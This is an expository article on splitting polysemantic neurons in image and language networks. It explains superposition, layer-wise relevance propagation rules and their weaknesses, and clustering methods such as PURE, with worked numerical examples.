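# Splitting polysemantic neurons into single-concept features with layer-wise relevance propagation

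## Neurons that respond to several things

An artificial neural network consists of many small numerical units called neurons. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what those neurons compute and how they combine to produce the network's behaviour. A recurring obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One family of methods, published from 2024 on, traces each of such a neuron's responses back to the earlier neurons that caused it, then splits the neuron according to those causes. The 2024 method takes the idea of tracing from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a score backwards through the network one layer at a time. But that method, and the two for image networks that followed in 2025 and 2026, use a simpler calculation. They multiply each earlier neuron's activation by a measure of how strongly that neuron affects the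 later one.

A network arranges its neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Often a simple function then acts on the total, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what any particular neuron will respond to. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the same small set of weights slides across the picture and produces an activation at every position. This grid of activations is called a channel. Interpretability researchers usually treat a channel as one neuron, for instance by taking its largest activation. The word "unit" can refer to either a single neuron or a channel.

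### Reading a neuron from its reference inputs

The standard way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large dataset through the network and keep the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, called its reference inputs. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They kept 100 images for each of the 2,048 neurons in its second-to-last layer. Because a neuron ignores much of each photograph, they also traced the activation back to the pixels and cropped each image to the part responsible for the activation. A person can then look at the crops and name what they have in common. The crops for neuron #1 show chains, and those for neuron #160 show the seashore.

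Other neurons in the same layer are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one concept, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. One polysemantic neuron has lipsticks and boars among its reference inputs. Neuron #1381 responds to printed letters and to orcas, and neuron #915 responds to badgers and to the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a channel in a ResNet-50 that responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers.

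It is hard to say how common polysemantic neurons are, because the count apparently depends on where one draws the line. Dreyer and colleagues sorted each neuron's crops into two groups using CLIP, a separate model that turns pictures into vectors so that similar pictures land close together. For a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons, the two groups were clearly further apart than the pictures within them. But when they drew five neurons at random for display, they judged three to be polysemantic, which would be unlikely if only a few hundred neurons qualified. Language models have such neurons too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 study of a small language model that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

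It can also be unclear whether two concepts are unrelated. Neuron #271 in the same ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and to dogs' ears, and CLIP separates the two. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that the neuron simply detects triangular shapes, in which case there is nothing to split. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines polysemantic neurons more strictly. Two distinct concepts must both activate the neuron strongly, and changing those activations must change the network's behaviour on both. A set of reference inputs can test only the first condition.

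A single label for a polysemantic neuron is misleading. If someone inspects a handful of crops from neuron #1381 and labels it "printed letters", the label will be wrong for every orca, and anyone who uses it to explain the classifier's decisions will report text in photographs of whales. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the risk is greatest when one concept dominates the reference inputs, because the other is then easy to overlook. Feature visualization, which generates an image to excite a neuron as strongly as possible, does not solve the problem. Hesse and colleagues note that the image may show one concept and hide the other. It may also blend the two, as it did for their clock-and-cauliflower channel.

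Reference inputs also have weaknesses unrelated to polysemanticity. They come only from the top of a neuron's activation range, so a concept that activates the neuron moderately may not appear among the first hundred. They can also look more meaningful than they are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review by Shi, Li and colleagues, cites a 2021 experiment on random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. The top-activating examples for these mixtures showed coherent patterns about as often as those for real neurons. Coherent reference inputs are therefore weak evidence that the network has a matching concept.

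### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Superposition is the best-known explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe, though people often use the two words interchangeably. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons, where a feature is roughly whatever in the network's activations corresponds to a concept. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training very small networks on artificial data.

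Shi and colleagues work through an example in which three features share two neurons. Each feature is assigned a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. A feature's reading is how far the pair of activations points along its direction. If only one feature is present, with strength *t*, the three readings are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, leaving only the correct one. The unwanted readings are called interference, and the scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activations are the same as when no feature is present. Few photographs contain both a lipstick and a boar, so those two features would be good candidates for sharing neurons.

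With three directions and two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as both 2026 reviews note. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, *A* and *B*, and two neurons, each of which starts out responding to one feature. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes the neurons carry (*A* − *B*)/√2 and (*A* + *B*)/√2, so both are polysemantic. The features are still not in superposition, because their directions remain at right angles. They don't interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers them completely.

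Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. Both reviews cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Even in these networks, random starting weights sometimes place several features on the same neuron, and training pressures can keep them there. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. Barez and colleagues therefore treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

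In the rotated example, half of the layer's information about *A* is in the other neuron, so even a clean split of one neuron into an *A* part and a *B* part would describe that neuron accurately but capture only part of how the layer represents *A*. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some concepts are encoded by combinations of channels, but argue that whatever a single channel encodes can itself count as a concept.

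### The best-known alternative

Most work on polysemanticity learns new features instead of interpreting neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained on the activations of one layer. The encoder turns the layer's activations *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and the decoder *D* rebuilds *h* from that list. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where the first term measures the rebuilding error, the second discourages having many active entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *z* is a candidate feature and is often easier to name than a neuron. But the rebuilding is never perfect, so a network that runs on the rebuilt activations behaves a little differently from the original. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives this imperfect rebuilding as its main argument for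 working with the existing neurons, which its method divides into parts that add up exactly to the original.

### The central hypothesis

Splitting a neuron requires a way to tell its concepts apart, and its activation alone is not enough. Suppose, for illustration, that the lipstick-and-boar neuron draws on two neurons in the layer below, one for glossy red surfaces and one for coarse dark hair, each with a weight of 2. The two lower neurons have activations of 3 and 0 on a lipstick, and 0 and 3 on a boar. The neuron's total is 6 both times, but the products of weight and activation are (6, 0) for the lipstick and (0, 6) for the boar, so they distinguish the two concepts.

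An attribution is a score for how much an earlier quantity contributed to a later one on a given input. A relevance vector is the list of attributions that explains one neuron's activation on one input, with one score for each neuron in an earlier layer. In the invented example, the relevance vectors are (6, 0) and (0, 6).

The scores describe part of a circuit. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of components and connections that together carry out a particular computation. The term became common with *Zoom In* (2020), an essay about finding meaningful algorithms in the connections between neurons. Splitting relies on a neuron's upstream circuit, the earlier neurons and connections that produce its activation on a given kind of input. Dreyer and colleagues suppose that a neuron becomes polysemantic because several circuits run through it.

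All of these methods are based on the hypothesis that when a neuron responds to two concepts, different earlier neurons activate it for each one. If so, tracing the causes of its activation can separate the two concepts. In practice, researchers look only at the layer directly below, assuming the difference will show up there.

The methods also need the converse to hold, though this is stated less often. They group relevance vectors and then treat each group as a concept, which works only if no single concept reaches the neuron by two separate routes. Otherwise, they will split one concept into two.

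Dreyer and colleagues present the hypothesis openly as an assumption in the 2024 paper, though Bağcı and colleagues, citing that paper and the 2025 one, describe it as a simple assumption that earlier work had established. Dreyer and colleagues checked it by plotting relevance vectors on a plane and looking for clusters, and by testing whether the resulting groups of pictures looked more alike. Hesse and colleagues made it part of their definition. They call a channel that matters to two classes of image polysemantic if its average relevance vectors for the two classes have a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. The clock-and-cauliflower channel scores 0.47, so it only just qualifies, and the two concepts evidently share much of their upstream circuit. More seriously, a channel that served two concepts through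 the *same* earlier channels would count as monosemantic on this definition, so success on the channels it selects cannot show how often the hypothesis is true.

### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers can use theory to work out the conditions under which separate concepts must have separate upstream circuits, and to construct cases where they do not. Theory alone cannot show whether a given trained network meets those conditions.

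Coherence scores are by far the most common evidence because they are easy to compute. A researcher splits the neuron, collects the reference inputs assigned to each part, and measures how similar they are, typically with a separate model such as CLIP. A good score shows that the inputs in each group are similar by that model's measure, but the network being studied may not separate them the same way, as the windmills and dogs' ears suggest. In language models, a feature can also be active on words with no conceptual link to whatever it tracks, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes, so a list of similar-looking words may not show what that is.

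Interventions test causes directly. If one set of earlier neurons causes the response to orcas, switching that set off should remove that response and leave the response to printed letters unchanged. Shi and colleagues rank this kind of result well above showing that some information is merely present in the activations. But an intervention can succeed even with a fairly crude split, as long as the split includes the neurons that matter most.

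The most demanding test uses a network whose correct decomposition is already known because someone planted or labelled the concepts. Only this test lets a researcher count the concepts that a method missed or invented. Dreyer and colleagues listed evaluation in controlled settings as future work in 2024. The test's weakness is realism, because a network with planted concepts may be far tidier than a ResNet-50. A method that recovers planted concepts such as lipstick and boar could still fail on neurons that nobody designed.

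## Tracing a neuron's activation back through the network

Dreyer and colleagues introduce their method with a drawing of a neuron that responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. An invented version with five inputs is small enough to trace by hand. It has no bias, the constant that a neuron normally adds to its weighted inputs. Each contribution in the table is an input's activation multiplied by its weight.

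| Input neuron | Weight | Activation (dog) | Contribution (dog) | Activation (maze) | Contribution (maze) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.0 | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Snout | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Corner | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Parallel lines | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 5.45 | | 5.15 |

The neuron's activation is 5.45 on the dog and 5.15 on the maze, so its output barely distinguishes the two images. The contributions to that activation distinguish them clearly, since the relevance vectors are (3, 1.6, 0, 0.35, 0.5) for the dog and (0.2, 0, 2.7, 1.75, 0.5) for the maze, with a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Most of that similarity comes from the fur and parallel-lines neurons, which contribute to both responses.

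The scores need both the weights and the activations. The weights are the same for every image, so scores based only on them would give the dog and the maze identical vectors. The activations do change, but a neuron can be active without affecting the one under study. For example, a sixth neuron that detected sky and had a weight of zero would be active on many outdoor photographs. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes a similar argument about pixels: a feature should count as relevant if the classifier reacts to it and it is present.

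### The basic rule

Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015 to find which pixels were responsible for an image classifier's prediction, so their backward pass starts with the prediction score at the output. At each step, the pass divides every neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it.

Write aᵢ for the activation of neuron i in one layer, and wᵢⱼ for its weight into neuron j in the next. Neuron i contributes zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, whose total is zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ. Suppose that neuron j already has a relevance score Rⱼ. The basic rule, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) set out in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, gives neuron i the same fraction of the score as it supplied of the total:

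Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

A neuron usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, so its own score is the sum of what it gets from all of them:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ

In the first step back from the dog-and-maze neuron, the relevance to be divided is the neuron's activation, 5.45. The fur neuron contributed 3 of this, so it receives (3/5.45) × 5.45 = 3. Relevance equals contribution in this step, but the two can differ one layer further back. On the dog image, the snout neuron has an activation of 2 but a relevance of 1.6, because its weight is 0.8. Suppose that three neurons feed it, with contributions of 1.2 from dark spots, 1.2 from a rounded outline and −0.4 from straight edges, which add up to its activation of 2. The rule multiplies each contribution by 1.6/2, which gives 0.96, 0.96 and −0.32. The negative score means that the straight edges reduced the snout neuron's activation, and therefore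 the response to the dog.

The dark-spot neuron might also feed the fur neuron. If it contributed 0.8 to the fur neuron's total of 3, it would receive 0.8 of relevance back from that neuron, raising its score from 0.96 to 1.76.

The three scores from the snout neuron add up to 1.6, the neuron's own score. This always happens, because the fractions zᵢⱼ/zⱼ for any one neuron add up to 1. Every layer's scores therefore have the same total, which is 5.45 for the dog image. Researchers call this property conservation. It makes individual scores easy to interpret, since a score of 1.6 means 1.6 out of the original 5.45.

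### Starting at a hidden neuron

An LRP pass can start at a hidden neuron instead of the network's output. One sets that neuron's relevance to its activation, sets the relevance of every other neuron in its layer to zero, and propagates relevance backward from there. The pass can also stop before it reaches the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to measure how strongly any two neurons in a network are associated, and ended the pass at the layer of interest. Dreyer and colleagues start at the polysemantic neuron and stop one layer below it.

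One could instead start from the score for a class such as "dog" and follow only the relevance that passes through the neuron. The neuron's score would then be whatever the later layers assigned to it, not 5.45. Under the basic rule, changing that score multiplies all the relevance below it by the same factor, so the relevance vector would keep its direction, or reverse it if the neuron counted as evidence against the class. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so starting at the neuron itself loses little when the aim is to sort its causes.

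Achtibat and colleagues generalize this filtering in concept relevance propagation (CRP). The user chooses a set of conditions, such as the class "dog" and the channel for fur. In each layer with a condition, CRP keeps the relevance of the chosen units and sets the rest to 0 before continuing. Layers without conditions follow the ordinary rule. In the five-input example, a condition on the fur neuron would keep its relevance of 3 and discard the other 2.45. Propagating the remaining relevance down to the pixels would show where the fur is, rather than everything that excited the dog-and-maze neuron.

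In a convolutional network, relevance flows between positions in the image as well as between channels. To measure how much a lower channel contributed to a higher one, Achtibat and colleagues add up the relevance over all positions in both channels. They applied this to a channel that responds to animals on branches, channel 102 in a late layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network. On a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, the relevance went mainly to channels for horizontal wood, knobby brown shapes, colourful feathers and colourful threads.

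They also remark that different paths can activate this channel, with feathers, threads or fur supplying one part of the response and something horizontal supplying the other. This may be one concept activating a neuron through separate paths, and a splitting method might divide "animal on a branch" into feathered animals and furry ones.

Achtibat and colleagues also recommend choosing as reference inputs the images on which a channel has the highest relevance to a prediction, because the network does not always make much use of a channel on the images that activate it most strongly. Dreyer and colleagues still used the most strongly activating images.

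### Gradient times activation

Dreyer and colleagues use a simpler calculation. They multiply each lower neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the upper neuron's activation changes as the lower one's does. Standard deep-learning software computes gradients automatically. In a network with ReLUs and no biases, this calculation gives the same result as the basic LRP rule.

Call the neuron to be explained k, and let gⱼ be the gradient of its activation with respect to the activation of neuron j. At the start, j is k itself, so gₖ = 1 and the starting relevance aₖ equals aₖgₖ. Now suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ holds for every neuron in some layer. If neuron j is active, the ReLU has left its total unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ, and the rule gives

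Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

An inactive neuron passes on no relevance, and no gradient flows through it. Summing over the active neurons gives Rᵢ = aᵢ · Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, Σⱼ wᵢⱼgⱼ is the gradient gᵢ, so the equality Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ also holds one layer down, and by the same argument in every layer below that.

We can check this with the dark-spot neuron. It has an activation of 2 and weights of 0.6 into the snout neuron and 0.4 into the fur neuron, which in turn have weights of 0.8 and 1.0 into the dog-and-maze neuron. The gradient is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.88, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives 1.76, as before.

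Over a single linear layer, the gradient is the weight, so the basic LRP rule and gradient times activation both reduce to the weight times the input, the calculation in the table. A splitting method that looks only one layer back can therefore use whichever is more convenient.

Real networks usually have biases. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, a version of LRP for language models, point out that a bias absorbs part of the relevance. With a bias of 1, the dog-and-maze neuron would have an activation of 6.45 on the dog, but the five inputs would still account for only 5.45. Bach and colleagues treated the bias as one more neuron with a constant activation of 1, so that the scores still add up to the activation, and gradient times activation agrees with this convention. Two other options are to leave the bias out of the calculation or to divide its share equally among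 the inputs. Equal division seems a poor choice for splitting neurons, because it would give the corner neuron a score of 0.2 on a dog image where it was inactive.

### What conservation does not guarantee

Conservation fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs. Assigning all 5.45 to the contrast neuron would conserve the score, and so would assigning 1.09 to each of the five inputs. The equal division, however, would make the dog and maze vectors point in the same direction, erasing the difference between the two concepts. *AttnLRP* therefore also requires the division to approximate how the layer computes its output.

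A conserved score may also differ from the effect of removing an input. If a neuron has contributions of +10 and −9, its activation is 1, and the basic rule gives the first input a score of 10. Removing that input would leave a total of −9, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the activation would fall by only 1. In the five-input example, the scores equal the effects of removal only because that neuron has no negative contributions.

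### Rules for contributions that cancel

The contributions of +10 and −9 also show why the basic rule can be unstable. A neuron with a relevance of 1 passes on scores of +10 and −9. If neurons further back do the same, the scores keep growing in magnitude while their total stays at 1, and a slight change to the image can rearrange them completely. The problem gets worse as the sum of the contributions approaches zero. If the negative contribution were −9.9, the two inputs would receive 100 times and −99 times the neuron's relevance.

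Applying the basic rule in every layer of a ReLU network makes the neuron's relevance shrink along with its total, so the scores don't explode. Mixing different rules removes that protection. Even when the scores don't explode, they have the same noise as the gradients they equal.

The epsilon rule adds a small number ε, with the same sign as zⱼ, to the denominator:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

With ε = 1, which is far too large for normal use, the scores of +10 and −9 become +5 and −4.5. These add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. If the contributions were +10 and +9, with a relevance of 19, the same ε would absorb only a twentieth of it. The rule therefore weakens scores from neurons whose inputs nearly cancel and barely changes the others, but it conserves relevance only approximately.

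The gamma rule favours positive contributions instead. It multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ and then applies the basic rule. With γ = 1, the +10 counts as +20 and the total becomes 11, so a relevance of 1 divides into about +1.82 and −0.82. The two scores still add up to 1, and they are no longer much larger than the relevance being divided. *AttnLRP* cites *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, for this rule.

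As γ grows, the division approaches +1 and 0, the result of the positive-only rule. This rule divides the relevance among the positive contributions and gives none to the negative ones, so no score can exceed the score it came from. The related alpha-beta rules weight the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 gives +2 and −1 in this case, while α = 1 and β = 0 gives the positive-only rule.

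How much these repairs matter depends on the network. *AttnLRP* reports visible noise in image transformers but not in language models, and uses the gamma rule only for image transformers. One of its tests removes parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and plots the model's confidence each time. The score is the gap between the two curves, and higher is better. On an image transformer, switching an earlier LRP variant from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06. In the five-input example, the basic, gamma and positive-only rules give the same result because every weight is positive.

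However, discarding negative contributions can assign relevance to parts of the input that have no net effect on the neuron. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the left half of an image and nothing from the right half. If we add two neurons that both respond to the right half with an activation of 10, and connect them to the original neuron with weights of +1 and −1, their contributions cancel and the network computes the same thing as before. Under the basic rule, the relevance they send back cancels too. The positive-only rule ignores the −10 and assigns 10/13 of the relevance to the right half. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a similar construction to move nearly all of the relevance in a VGG19 network to image regions with no connection to the output in question, without changing the network's function.

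### Rules whose result hardly depends on the later layers

A more serious objection is that a pass using the positive-only rule through many layers ends up with nearly the same result wherever it started, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie*.

An example with two neurons per layer shows why. Suppose that each step gives 60% of a neuron's relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. A score that starts entirely on the first neuron becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). A score that starts entirely on the second becomes (0.496, 0.504) after three steps. The two results are so close that it is nearly impossible to tell which neuron the pass started from.

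In general, one step of the positive-only rule multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A theorem shows that, under conditions that ordinary fully connected layers meet, the product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same direction. Convolutions slow this convergence, and negative shares can prevent it. If each neuron passed on 200% and −100% of its score instead, a score on the first neuron would become (2, −1), (5, −4) and (14, −13), while a score on the second would end at (−13, 14). These results remain clearly different, but they grow at every step, which is the instability the positive-only rule was meant to avoid.

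To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with pairs of random vectors, passed them back through the network, and compared their directions. They used 200 images on each of three networks, including VGG-16 and ResNet-50. With nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity of the pairs rose to at least 0.99. On VGG-16, the positive-only rule also produced practically the same heatmap for the "Persian cat" score as for the "King Charles spaniel" score. The vectors did not converge under the basic rule, which they class with the gradient methods because of the equivalence proved above.

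Mixing rules helped less than its users had hoped. A common recipe applies the basic rule to the final fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutions, but Sixt and colleagues found that convergence then began at the convolutions. On VGG-16, the later layers could still brighten or darken whole regions of the heatmap, but they could not change which details stood out within a region. Another proposal subtracts the heatmap for the competing classes from that of the chosen class. Sixt and colleagues judged that it left the underlying problem in place.

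Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) defended LRP in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*; five of the six had co-written the original 2015 LRP paper. They criticized a test, also used by Sixt and colleagues, in which a researcher replaces trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checks whether the heatmap changes. They proved that the usual measure of change favors noise, so a random heatmap scores very well. They also argued that a faithful heatmap should sometimes stay the same. When they randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated with the original ones, because connections that bypass the layer carried much of the signal. In a test that blurs the regions with the highest relevance, several LRP variants clearly outperformed gradient times input.

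These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomization test. But the main text of the reply does not address the convergence theorem, and the experiment with random relevance vectors does not change the network's weights. The blurring test is also inconclusive. As Sixt and colleagues note, ImageNet photographs usually contain one class of object, so a heatmap that highlights the object will score well even if it would look the same for any other class.

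Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, try to explain why the heatmaps are insensitive. They show that dropping negative terms pulls the relevance towards the input. In a network with one large hidden layer and random weights, the result is approximately a copy of the input. They conclude that such heatmaps show which input information the network uses, and should not be read as scores. That may be acceptable for a heatmap of an image, but a relevance vector that mostly copied the lower layer's activations would be little better than the activations themselves.

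The objection doesn't apply to the relevance vectors that Dreyer and colleagues cluster. They compute these vectors using gradient times activation over a single layer, so there is no long product of matrices to converge. The objection could apply to the cropped reference images, because making them requires tracing relevance all the way to the pixels. It would also matter if someone clustered whole upstream circuits, which Dreyer and colleagues suggest for future work, and traced them with positive-only rules.

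### Changes for transformers

Most language models are transformers, which represent each word or piece of a word as a vector and repeatedly update these vectors. Attention layers mix information between positions in the text, and between them are blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A neuron in a simple MLP block still computes a weighted sum and applies an activation function, so tracing its activation to its immediate inputs again gives weight times input, up to a common factor. But those inputs are coordinates of a vector that all the earlier layers have added to, and reaching the earlier neurons means going back through operations that the basic rule was not designed for. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks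 and did not redistribute relevance through the MLP blocks.

By default, *AttnLRP* approximates each operation, near the current input, by a weighted sum plus a constant. The terms of the sum receive relevance in proportion to their size, and the constant absorbs the rest. This works badly for some operations, which need special rules. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) use similar rules to estimate how a language model's output would change if some of its internal activations were swapped. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, their estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for estimates from plain gradients.

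**Activation functions.** Many transformers use smooth functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. Both papers pass a neuron's relevance through the function unchanged, since only one input can receive it. With these smooth functions, gradient times activation no longer agrees with LRP. For an input of 1, GELU returns about 0.84, but its gradient times the input is about 1.08, so the shortcut assigns the input more relevance than the output had.

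**Normalization.** Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a standard size. Doubling every entry of the input leaves the output practically unchanged, so the gradient along that direction is close to zero, and the general recipe would let the constant absorb about 99% of the relevance. Both papers solve this by treating the divisor as a fixed number, so the normalization becomes ordinary multiplication and the relevance passes through.

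An attention layer computes weights that determine how much each position takes from every other one, then multiplies these weights by vectors called values. Both factors depend on the input. If an attention weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 5, the contribution is 3. Gradient times activation would give 3 to each factor, 6 in all. *AttnLRP* gives each factor 1.5, then passes the weight's share back through the softmax, the function that turns raw attention scores into weights adding up to 1. Because softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, *AttnLRP* lets a constant absorb part of the relevance there. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the attention weight fixed and give all 3 to the value. Their version is simpler and conserves the score, but it cannot trace why the model attended to that position.

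Some MLP blocks use gated activations, where one signal is multiplied by another that gates it. This causes the same double counting as in attention, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues deal with it by giving each signal half of the relevance.

The different treatments of attention would produce different relevance vectors for the same neuron, and some evidence favors the treatment in *AttnLRP*. *AttnLRP* applied its removal test to LLaMA 2-7b, a language model, as it predicted the next word of Wikipedia articles. Its method scored 10.93, against 7.85 for an earlier version of LRP that holds the attention weights fixed. Gradient times input scored 0.18, hardly better than a random order, so this shortcut works poorly for a whole transformer even though it is exact for a ReLU network. However, the developers of the winning method ran the test themselves, and it scores the relevance of input words,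 not of hidden neurons.

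## Splitting the neuron: clusters of causes and rewritten weights

A relevance vector explains a single response of a neuron. To split the neuron, researchers sort many of these vectors into groups and turn each group into something that represents one concept. The published methods differ mainly in the last step. PURE, the 2024 method, uses the groups to label the neuron's responses without changing the network. The 2025 and 2026 methods divide the neuron's incoming weights among new units that together reproduce the original neuron.

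### Clustering heatmaps and activations

Researchers clustered explanations before anyone used them to split neurons. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to catch classifiers that reach the right answer for the wrong reason. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner.) A person can inspect only a limited number of heatmaps and can easily miss a shortcut that the classifier uses on one image in fifty. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for every image of interest and clusters the heatmaps, so a rare strategy can appear as its own small cluster.

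*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the clustering step, in which each heatmap becomes a node in a graph and more similar heatmaps have stronger links. Spectral clustering then splits the graph into groups with strong links inside and weak links to everything else. This works even when the groups have irregular shapes.

SpRAy explains a whole prediction in terms of pixels, so moving a dog from the left half of a photograph to the right changes the heatmap. The dog's position has much less effect on a hidden neuron's relevance vector, because that vector has one entry per channel.

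The closest ancestor of the splitting methods does work on single neurons, but it clusters activations. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, took the 100 images that most excited a neuron in Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier. For each image, they recorded the activations of all 2,048 channels in the neuron's own layer, averaged over positions. They clustered these vectors twice:

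- Agglomerative clustering starts with every image as its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until the distance between them exceeds a threshold. This determined the number of groups.
- k-means sorts points into a fixed number of groups, *k*. It assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. This produced the final groups and made it easy to drop outliers.

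They discarded groups with fewer than five images, averaged the activation vectors in each remaining group, and rescaled the average to length 1. The result is a concept vector, a direction in the layer's activation space.

Neuron 35 responded to apples, sports pitches and, in three pictures, a net-like pattern. The apples and pitches became concept vectors, but the nets were dropped because a concept needed at least five images. Neuron 1 responded to underwater scenes. The method separated scuba divers from scenes such as coral at one threshold but merged them at a higher one. The number of concepts it finds in a neuron therefore depends partly on a setting that someone has to choose, a problem that recurs in the later methods.

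Unlike any method that splits a single neuron, a concept vector can describe a concept spread over many neurons in the layer. But it no longer describes the neuron itself. The apple direction mixes all 2,048 channels, so a picture could score highly on it while neuron 35 stayed inactive.

Dreyer and colleagues raise a different objection, that a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture, including things the neuron ignores. For example, neuron #1028 in one of their networks responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its reference images also contain airplanes and others contain boats, which pushes the activation vectors apart even though the neuron is responding to the same thing each time. Relevance vectors should be less affected by these other objects.

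### PURE and its virtual neurons

PURE therefore clusters relevance vectors from the layer below. It has four steps:

1. Take the neuron's 100 reference images.
2. For each image, compute a relevance vector one layer back, using gradient times activation.
3. Run k-means on the 100 vectors. Each cluster centre, or centroid, represents one virtual neuron.
4. For a new image, compute its relevance vector and find the nearest centroid.

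The code that Dreyer and colleagues published follows the same order, and stores all the activations and relevances before any clustering begins.

The experiments trace relevance only to the next layer down. The paper doesn't specify which layer that is, and in a ResNet it is ambiguous. The last block of ResNet-50 contains three convolutions and a shortcut that carries the block's input past them. If the lower layer is the input to the last convolution, each relevance vector has 512 entries and is weight times input, up to a rescaling. If it is the output of the previous block, the vector has 2,048 entries and summarizes all three convolutions and the shortcut. In both cases, the vector covers only a small part of the upstream circuit.

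k-means always returns as many clusters as the user requests. The main experiments request two, so PURE would also cut a perfectly monosemantic neuron in half. The opposite problem arises with neuron #141 in ResNet-50, which seems to respond to three things. Two clusters cannot separate them all. Dreyer and colleagues also tried three, four and five clusters, but they used the same number for every neuron in a given run. Someone who wants to use PURE on a particular neuron still has to decide how many concepts it has.

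*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes a similar procedure for neurons in MLP blocks that does not fix the number of clusters in advance. It multiplies each input to the neuron by its weight, as in the five-input example, then applies agglomerative clustering with a distance threshold of 0.5. The clustering also produces a tree of merges, which can show that two of a neuron's features are related and a third is not. The threshold must still be chosen, but the same threshold can give different neurons different numbers of clusters.

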